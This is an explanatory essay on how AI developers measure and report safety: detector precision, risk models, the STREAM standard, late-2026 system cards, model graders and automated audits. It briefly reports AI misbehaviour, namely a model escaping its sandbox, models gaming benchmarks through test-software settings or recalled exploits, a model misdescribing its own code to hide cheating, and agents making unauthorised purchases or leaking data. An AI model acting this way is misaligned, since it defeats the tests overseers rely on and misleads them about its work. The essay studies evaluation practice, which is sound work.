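A good detector can be wrong most of the times it flags an image. For example, a detector might catch 95% of harmful images and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Its recall is the share of harmful images it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are right. The table shows this detector's results on a million images.

| Harmful images | Harmful images caught | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
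|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

In the last row, about ten flags are wrong for each one that is right, so a website that closed the account behind every flag would punish mostly innocent users. The detector could still be very useful, because human reviewers would check 1,095 images instead of a million. But a website that planned its review team using the precision in the first row would find far fewer real cases among its flags than it expected.

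This matters in practice to anyone using the classifier for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI (2026) documented in a model card on 16 November. The classifier estimates whether a new image, including one made with AI, is abusive. It complements the older method of comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known material. The card includes a section on understanding precision, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) commends OpenAI for explaining why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real uploads.

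The card follows the 2018 template more closely than the long system cards for chatbots do. It covers the classifier's architecture, data, training, intended uses and known limitations, and OpenAI breaks the results down by estimated age, race and sex. Possessing such images is a crime in most places, so OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that receives reports of them.

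OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right. Neither figure gives the share of flagged images that were abusive, which could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

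Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results too, and each measured something different:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is a precision figure for the most confident flags only.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall for one type of image.

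Putting 72%, 25% and 90% in a league table would be meaningless.

The most important result in the card is the breakdown of detection rates by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images in the Black-tagged group two and a half to four times as often. The smallest gap, 23 points, is far too large to dismiss as noise, since even with only 100 independent images per group, its 95% interval would be about plus or minus 12 points. Whether websites would see the same gap depends on how closely the test images resemble the ones their users upload.

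Rodriguez and colleagues praise the card because safety teams can use it to set detection thresholds and plan human review, and because makers of other classifiers have published nothing comparable. ROOST, which provides free safety software, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier and credits OpenAI with disclosing that results were weaker on the youngest children and that it had not tested video. These reviewers are outside OpenAI but have interests of their own. ROOST built the classifier into its software at launch, and several of the reviewers, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 proposal for model cards, had already campaigned for cards of this kind.

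Rodriguez and colleagues also want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the racial gap and show that it has improved. They note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and want the field to agree on standard metrics. OpenAI called for shared, independent benchmarking of all such detectors.

Standard metrics would still need a written explanation, because two detectors could have the same recall but miss different images. Some developers train detectors on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the combined approach can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

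### From a test score to an estimate of risk

A failure rate becomes a measure of risk only when someone combines it with how often the situation arises and how much harm follows. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as a product:

risk = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten cyberattacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier steps worked. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that an attack succeeds, so on average 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the last probability from 10% to 30%, the expected damage triples to $60 million. If it also lets each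 group double its attempts, the expected damage rises to $120 million.

The difficult part is finding out how much a given model changes each number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk. For cyberattacks, their lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, which they prune using historical data and plausibility.
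2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of each step and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI, from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose a benchmark whose tasks resemble a step in the scenario.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a certain difficulty.
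6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing values repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

Benchmark designers can make the fourth step easier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biological abilities, recommends tasks that match individual steps of a path to harm, so that testers can estimate whether a model could help with the whole path.

The fifth step depends on expert judgement, because nobody has measured how solving a particular hacking exercise changes the number of ransomware gangs. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an early workshop that tried the approach with scores on one cybersecurity benchmark. Murray, Quarks and colleagues then built models of nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They asked 43 cybersecurity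 experts to help with the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and nine agreed. The process called for about 50 estimates from each expert, all with a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates were least reliable for the most capable models. Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If the number of attackers and the damage per attack could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of nine. One expert gave an estimate a third the size of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the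 same answer for every level of difficulty.

Experts are scarce, so the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists and estimate the values for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the modeled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

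Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model, which a test score does not measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for access through a public interface, below 1 for restricted access, and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The values in their cyber calculation are illustrative assumptions. Their starting estimate of the world's annual losses to cybercrime is also uncertain, at $500 billion with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any number.

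### The case for numbers

Numbers let people compare a risk with other risks and with agreed limits. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues note that this amounts to one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can test a design against that limit, but they could disagree indefinitely about whether the design is "very safe".

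AI developers' thresholds still leave room for that kind of disagreement. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "sufficient uplift" and harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold, from April 2025, refers to what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Expressing both as expected harm would at least show how far apart they are.

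A numerical prediction is also useful because it can be shown to be wrong. If a developer predicts that a model will "significantly increase" cybercrime, almost any outcome fits. Murray and colleagues argue that if the developer instead predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly damage barely changes, someone should review the assumptions. Experts who have written down numbers can also find the step on which they disagree, even before any outcome is known.

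But few safety numbers have these advantages yet. A comparison is less reliable when the two tests differ, as developers' tests often do. Researchers also have little data on harm caused by AI against which to check a prediction. Checking an estimate after a catastrophe doesn't help much, since the purpose of the estimate is to prevent the catastrophe. Aviation engineers can set a limit of one in a billion because they can test parts and have decades of accident records. AI developers who copied that limit without comparable evidence could not tell whether they had met it.

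This objection is a strong reason not to treat current estimates as precise, but it gives little reason to stop making them. A developer who decides to release a model has already judged the risk acceptable, and stating that judgement as a range gives others something definite to challenge.

### The case for words

Tests cover only the risks their designers thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lean towards attacks that have happened before, and could omit something like an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-written worm. They think this is reasonable over twelve months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total. That defence is weaker for a card about a new model, because the model's abilities may make a new kind of attack possible. When Mythos 5.1 escaped its sandbox, a description of the event was more informative than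 a rate of escapes per session.

Words also convey context better than numbers do. A model that can design proteins poses different risks in a locked-down hospital system than it does when anyone can download it. A developer can describe that difference in a sentence, but the exposure factor in a risk model would mostly be a guess for now.

A dollar figure can suggest false precision, because readers may take "$60 million a year" as a finding when it is the product of several guesses. Averages can also mislead. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total when much of the risk comes from rare, enormous losses, which they would model separately. Harms that are easy to count may also draw attention away from other harms. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

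Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers, who need to know where the real risks are and who is responsible for them.

Someone who prefers numbers can answer that vague words hide the same guesses. "Low risk" may mean one chance in a hundred to the writer and one in a million to the reader. A range is a more honest remedy for false precision than an adjective, and it can be wide. An assessor who can't defend "3%" may well be able to defend "between 1% and 10%". Murray and colleagues discuss several alternatives, including a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) in which assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each span orders of magnitude.

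For biological weapons, the evidence may not support even a broad numerical range, but a developer can still make a verbal judgement testable. It can name the scenario, report the test results that bear on each step, and state before testing which result would change its mind. A claim such as "The model could not replace a rare expert" is hard to dispute on its own. The developer can make it much easier to dispute by committing to withdraw it if people with basic training, working with the model, complete a specified laboratory task that has so far required such an expert.

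## Do the reported results support the safety conclusions drawn from them?

To justify releasing a model, a developer has to get from a test score to a decision in five steps. This invented example follows one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025):

1. Result: a model scores 45% on a multiple-choice test about fixing failed laboratory procedures.
2. Baseline: science undergraduates score 60% on the same test.
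3. Threshold: before the test, the developer decided that a score below 60% would show that the model lacks expert-level skill at this task.
4. Conclusion: the model cannot give novices that kind of expert help.
5. Decision: the developer releases it without extra protections against biological misuse.

If the model had scored 75%, the developer could not have concluded from that alone that it could guide someone through real laboratory work, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks this skill, but passing is only weak evidence that it has it. McCaslin and colleagues call 60% a "rule-out" threshold. A "rule-in" threshold needs a test so demanding that passing it is strong evidence of a dangerous ability.

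Any of the steps from a test score to a safety conclusion can fail. The score may be too low because the testers gave the model few tools, or because the model refused to answer. The people who supplied the baseline may have taken a harder version of the test. The developer may have chosen the threshold after seeing the score, or never stated one. If several tests disagree, the conclusion depends on how the developer weighs them. If a developer releases a model with dangerous abilities because it trusts the safeguards, the decision depends on evidence about those safeguards.

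### The STREAM standard

STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford, GovAI (an AI governance institute) and SecureBio (a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks). They published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version is for benchmarks of models' chemical and biological abilities. It is not sufficient for red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model, or for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

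The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability; which scores would rule it in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers; how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards in force; prompts and tools |
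| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; what would have overturned it; disagreements about the results |

Graders award one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. A developer earns half a point on thresholds, for instance, by stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. The full point requires the score ranges, a justification for them, and a statement of whether the developer set them before running the test. No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a model does.

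The information must appear in the report itself, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark contains it. McCaslin and colleagues make an exception for hazardous or proprietary details. Developers can withhold these without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

As with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a high score reflects disclosure rather than safety, so a report could meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test.

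### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the STREAM standard, used it to grade reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. All three reports predate STREAM, so the grades reflect what the companies disclosed before anyone asked for these particular items.

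In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, the description of one laboratory protocol test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the description of a set of long-form questions met 8 of 22. No test description did better than 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, or better than 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reed and colleagues also selected the best treatment of each criterion from across the reports. These met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight in full, so developers could have improved considerably by copying one another. None of the reports met the other seven. In particular, no developer gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have overturned its conclusions. The last omission most weakens a safety claim, because a developer could then have called any score reassuring.

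Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other publications and found the model ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved on its predecessors, but not that it had caught up with experts. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favors the model on SecureBio's virology test, where the experts had to identify every correct answer and the model had to identify only one.

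OpenAI also used the easier format of that test, and o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models on the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This improvement in a worrying ability did not show up on the easier format, possibly because both models had reached its ceiling. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released the report, but a safety conclusion can still depend heavily on a detail like this, which few readers would notice.

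Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman had been more critical in June 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly objected that companies reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous abilities, then declared the models safe enough without explaining why those results supported that conclusion.

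OpenAI's biological tests of o3 are his clearest example. The model did so well on one of the four tests that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning that scores were too high for it to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain what result would have changed this conclusion.

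Stein-Perlman's second complaint was weak elicitation. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The score with several attempts is the relevant one when a user can easily recognise which attempt worked. Outside researchers also raised a Meta model's score on one set of cyber tests from 5% to 100% through better elicitation.

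Anyone can check the complaint about missing explanations by reading the reports, and Reed and colleagues' findings largely support it. A developer that has a reason for its conclusion can easily fix the problem by writing the reason down. The complaint about elicitation is harder to assess from outside. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, because the public information does not allow a systematic analysis. They show that elicitation can go badly wrong, but not how often it does. At least one example is also ambiguous. METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model on the same AI research tasks, but Anthropic had cautioned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

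Weak elicitation undermines a finding of safety more than a finding of danger. It does not explain the problem with o3, whose scores were already high. Better elicitation might have raised them further, and OpenAI's conclusion would then have needed even more explanation.

An unsupported conclusion can still be true. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, although the tests Meta relied on could not have shown this.

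### The case for saying less

Security is the most serious reason for withholding detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers of disclosure in its *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations. Developers would publish their main findings, public benchmark results and the limitations of their studies. They would share fully specified threat models and detailed interpretation of the results only with trusted networks, and would disclose a model's specific vulnerabilities privately.

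So the public would normally miss much of the interpretation that Stein-Perlman wants. Security is a good reason to redact a pathogen's name or a step in a procedure, but not to withhold a threshold such as "the average expert's score", which would not help an attacker.

Secrecy about elicitation is easier to defend. Reed and colleagues suggest that prompts and tools may be commercially valuable or useful to attackers, and recommend that an independent body check the details and vouch for them. They also accept that developers may have good reasons not to commit to fixed scores while the science is young. As a compromise, they propose that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, and remain free to revise it.

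A developer that takes the precaution of assuming its model is dangerous no longer has to prove the model safe. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical capability, while acknowledging that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. If the classification was wrong, OpenAI had added unnecessary safeguards rather than released a dangerous model. This largely answers Stein-Perlman for that threshold, although the safety case then depends on whether the safeguards work. It does not help with a higher threshold that the developer still says its model has not reached.

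### System cards from late 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra supplies much of what was missing for o3. At the High level, a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skills that it considers a bottleneck for novices, and it based every threshold on the performance of human experts. Astra is trained to refuse some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success.

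| Test | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

For the hands-on knowledge test, the threshold is the score you would get by giving the most common expert answer to each question. For the other three, it is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the group.

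Whether Astra reached the threshold on the hands-on knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to answer at least ten of those 16 correctly to reach the threshold. Counting all 16 as correct is the cautious choice, and because OpenAI published both scores, readers can see how much this choice changes the score.

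Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI classified it as High. OpenAI says laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. It gives no rule for combining the four results, so readers can't tell whether exceeding two thresholds would have been enough for that classification.

The reasoning is weaker at the "Critical" level, which concerns help for experts creating new threats. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four current tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the level. No expert had taken these tests to provide a baseline. OpenAI based three of the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and the fourth on guidance from its own and outside experts. It describes all four as preliminary. Readers have little reason to believe that a model just below a threshold is safe and one just above it is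 not.

Astra did reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level in words, for example as finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before the release, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule this level out. The card goes further and concludes from benchmarks and expert testing that Astra meets it. Astra got a perfect score on one benchmark, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and it did much better than its predecessor. Because of the card's conclusion, OpenAI initially planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities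 to a group of testers.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 also includes thresholds, which the company calls "benchmarks of notable capability". One is for the same virology test, on which expert participants averaged 22% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.80. Anthropic already treated its recent models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so these results support an existing precaution. They cannot establish whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

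### When tests saturate

A rule-out test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails it. A pass may not show that the model has the ability, because the test may be too easy. As models improve, these tests stop being useful one after another. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to assess High cyber capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biological tests in the table.

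Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but their results are more difficult to interpret. Many scientists can provide a comparison score on a test of ordinary laboratory skills, but few can show what a world-leading weapons specialist would score. Hard tests can also be faulty. OpenAI is retiring a protein test on which Astra scored zero against a threshold of 30%. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred how many correct answers each question had from the name of a setting in the test software. Another test being retired used a computer model's predictions as the answer key, so a higher score might mean only that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

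The available tests do not settle whether Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons is right. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two automated tests of biological design. On the first, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 people with relevant skills. On the second, it used its own knowledge to outperform a specialised protein model. Anthropic fairly describes success on such tests as necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous ability. Failure would therefore have ruled the ability out, but the model passed, which leaves the question open.

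The conclusion therefore rested mainly on human judgement. Experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Reviewers reported that the model rarely had new ideas, presented overly optimistic plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

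Another exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists, working with experts in the use of language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic acknowledged that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise. This is some evidence that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge, though the generalists also had doctorates and the task was only to write a plan.

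Elicitation remains a problem even when experts do the testing. The experts generally tested an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version had more pronounced weaknesses than the released one. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence in its conclusion. In June 2026 it had already described the same conclusion about Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

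Recent models have also beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research was progressing. It concluded that the model was below the threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling of that pace. A doubling is a clear criterion, but Anthropic redacted many of the underlying measures from its public risk report. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to those for AI research and novel weapons.

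In November 2026 Anthropic decided that the next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below the AI research threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed this, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to 2 and its range extends well above it, whether the model is below the threshold depends on how Anthropic measures the pace of research and what it counts as sustained.

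Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 could not replace the experts needed for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have changed the company's decision. He thinks this kind of judgement usually leads to good decisions. He worries that when each model is only modestly better than the last, nobody will recognise in advance the one that finally matters.

Anthropic could answer that question in advance, because its rating scale already has a level for the relevant expertise. Before the next round, it could announce how many experts it will consult and how many ratings of 4 would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. It could still depart from that rule, but it would have to explain why.

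## Can automated tests supply the safety numbers?

Expert ratings are slow to collect, and models change often. The list of system cards in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* includes October 2026 updates for two GPT-6 models that the company had released only the month before. Automated tests can keep up with that pace. A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Fix the version. The developer records exactly which model it is testing, with which prompts, tools and safeguards.
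2. Run the test suite. Software sends the model a set of tasks, often several times each, and stores every answer.
3. Score the answers. A simple program can mark multiple-choice questions. For open-ended replies, a model grader (a language model used to score another model's answers) decides whether each reply broke a rule.
4. Calculate the rates, with confidence intervals.
5. Write the results to a machine-readable field, a labelled place in a file where other software can find them.
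6. Repeat the run when the model, its prompts or its safeguards change.

A record of the prompts matters because they can greatly change a comparison. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces for unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 18.8% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the models were given the instructions about asking for approval that users' agents normally receive, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate therefore went from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

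A setup error can also make test results wrong without anyone noticing. OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test.

### Four tools and their current state

Google's Model Card Toolkit was an early attempt to automate the writing of model cards. Fang and Miao (2020) described the software in *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*. It used the records of a training run to fill in the make-up of the data and the model's performance figures. The developer then added intended uses, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations by hand. Google later turned the toolkit into a volunteer project, as codesue announced on GitHub in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. The owner of the original code repository archived it in September 2024.

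Hugging Face offers a newer system that handles only scores. A model's files can include a short text file that lists a benchmark, a task and the score, which appears on the model's page. The date, a link to the logs and notes on the setup are optional. A benchmark's own file can specify the grader. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the grader is OpenAI's o3-mini. Results get a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with standard software.

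The system launched in February 2026, and in December Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* still labelled it a work in progress. The benchmarks given there as examples all test knowledge or reasoning, and so far the system holds mostly capability scores. The documented format has no field for a confidence interval, so a developer would have to put one in the notes.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) published safety scores comparing the company's models on forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), factual errors and conflicting instructions. For forbidden content, a model grader checked whether the tested model gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests. OpenAI planned to update the page periodically so that readers could follow models after launch, but in February 2026 the page still listed its last update as 14 May 2025.

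OpenAI reruns tests but publishes the results in separate documents. In August 2026 it issued new results for an updated GPT-5.6 model on forbidden content, images, mental health conversations, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in material the model reads). Many other developers do less, and Mamirov and colleagues report that even major changes to a model rarely lead to new documentation.

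AILuminate gives safety grades to models from many companies. MLCommons, a consortium that also runs AI performance benchmarks, released version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A group of specially tuned models grades the answers. By mid-2026 MLCommons offered public grades for systems in English and French, was developing tests in Chinese and Hindi, and had a draft version for jailbreaks.

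The grades are relative to a reference system. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems earned "Very Good", meaning they did somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". A buyer who sees "Very Good" on a card therefore still needs to know how often the reference system fails. MLCommons also withheld the names of the systems in the jailbreak results, so nobody can yet copy those grades into a card.

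### Emissions sections written by software

In 2022, software was already filling in the environmental impact section of hundreds of model cards. Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 Hugging Face cards and found that only 639 had this section. In 542 of those, the wording exactly matched the templates of two model-building tools, AutoNLP (374) and AutoTrain (168), which appeared to have written them. People wrote at most 97 of the sections by hand.

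Such a tool can easily estimate emissions. It runs the training, so it can record the computing time and convert it to carbon dioxide with a standard calculation, and the template has a place for the result. Environmental and training sections became more common over time, while the other sections Liang and colleagues tracked became rarer. People seem to report a well-defined quantity when it takes no effort.

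This does not show whether the estimates were accurate, and a mistake in a template would recur in every card that used it. Automation also affected fewer than 2% of the cards. A jailbreak rate would be harder to automate, because it has no agreed unit, someone has to choose the attacks and pay for the tests, and the developer may not like the result.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Suppose a model grader catches 90% of rule violations and correctly clears 98% of harmless answers. It reports that a model broke the rules in 3% of its answers. If p is the true violation rate, the reported rate combines violations the grader caught with harmless answers it wrongly flagged:

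0.03 = 0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)

p = (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 0.011

The true rate is about 1.1%. In 10,000 answers there would be about 114 violations, of which the grader would catch 102. It would also flag 198 of the 9,886 harmless answers, giving 300 flags in all, and about two-thirds of them would be wrong. The general formula is:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

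Grader errors can also hide a real difference between models. If the same grader gives a second model a rate of 2.5%, that model looks only slightly better than the first, but its corrected rate is about 0.6%, half the first model's corrected rate.

The correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless answers instead of 2%, the first model's true rate falls from 1.1% to about 0.6%. If it flags only 1%, the true rate is about 2.2%. People would have to check about 3,000 harmless answers to measure a false alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point. They would also need to check answers from the model under test, because a grader that works well on one model's style of reply may misclassify another's.

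Grader errors matter most when the reported rate is tiny. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn in a simulation, and used a model grader to look for misaligned behaviour. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object, against 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless attempt in 2,000, about 27 of each model's flags would be false, leaving about 7 real failures for Astra and 46 for Sol. As long as the grader makes false alarms equally often for both models, Astra still has the lower failure rate, but its true rate could be a fraction of the reported one. It could also be higher if the grader misses many violations. Apart from deliberate tests of the grader, every flag that OpenAI has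 ever seen at the highest severity level was a false alarm.

Developers have also checked graders for particular biases. Anthropic ran and scored its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, using both the new model and an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, reports that the trends were consistent and that there was no evidence the new model favoured itself. Two models from the same company could still share other blind spots.

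Answer length is another source of bias. HealthBench awards points for each criterion an answer meets, so longer answers have more chances to score. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, while Astra scored 56.9 with answers averaging 1,760. OpenAI adjusts for length by deducting about three points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. After adjustment, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. If a card reports only one of the two scores, that choice determines which model appears to win.

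Human checkers make mistakes too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how a tester skimmed attempts that a grader had marked as cheating and concluded that the grader was faulty. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader had been right. If the people labelling the sample believe a model's account of its work, they will overestimate how often the grader raises false alarms.

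### Audits run by models

A fixed test suite contains only situations written in advance, whereas in an automated behavioural audit one model improvises situations for another. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. As Anthropic describes the process, a researcher writes short instructions for a scenario. An auditor model then talks to the model under test, invents tools for it to use and makes up the results. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Researchers then read the most interesting transcripts and revise the scenarios.

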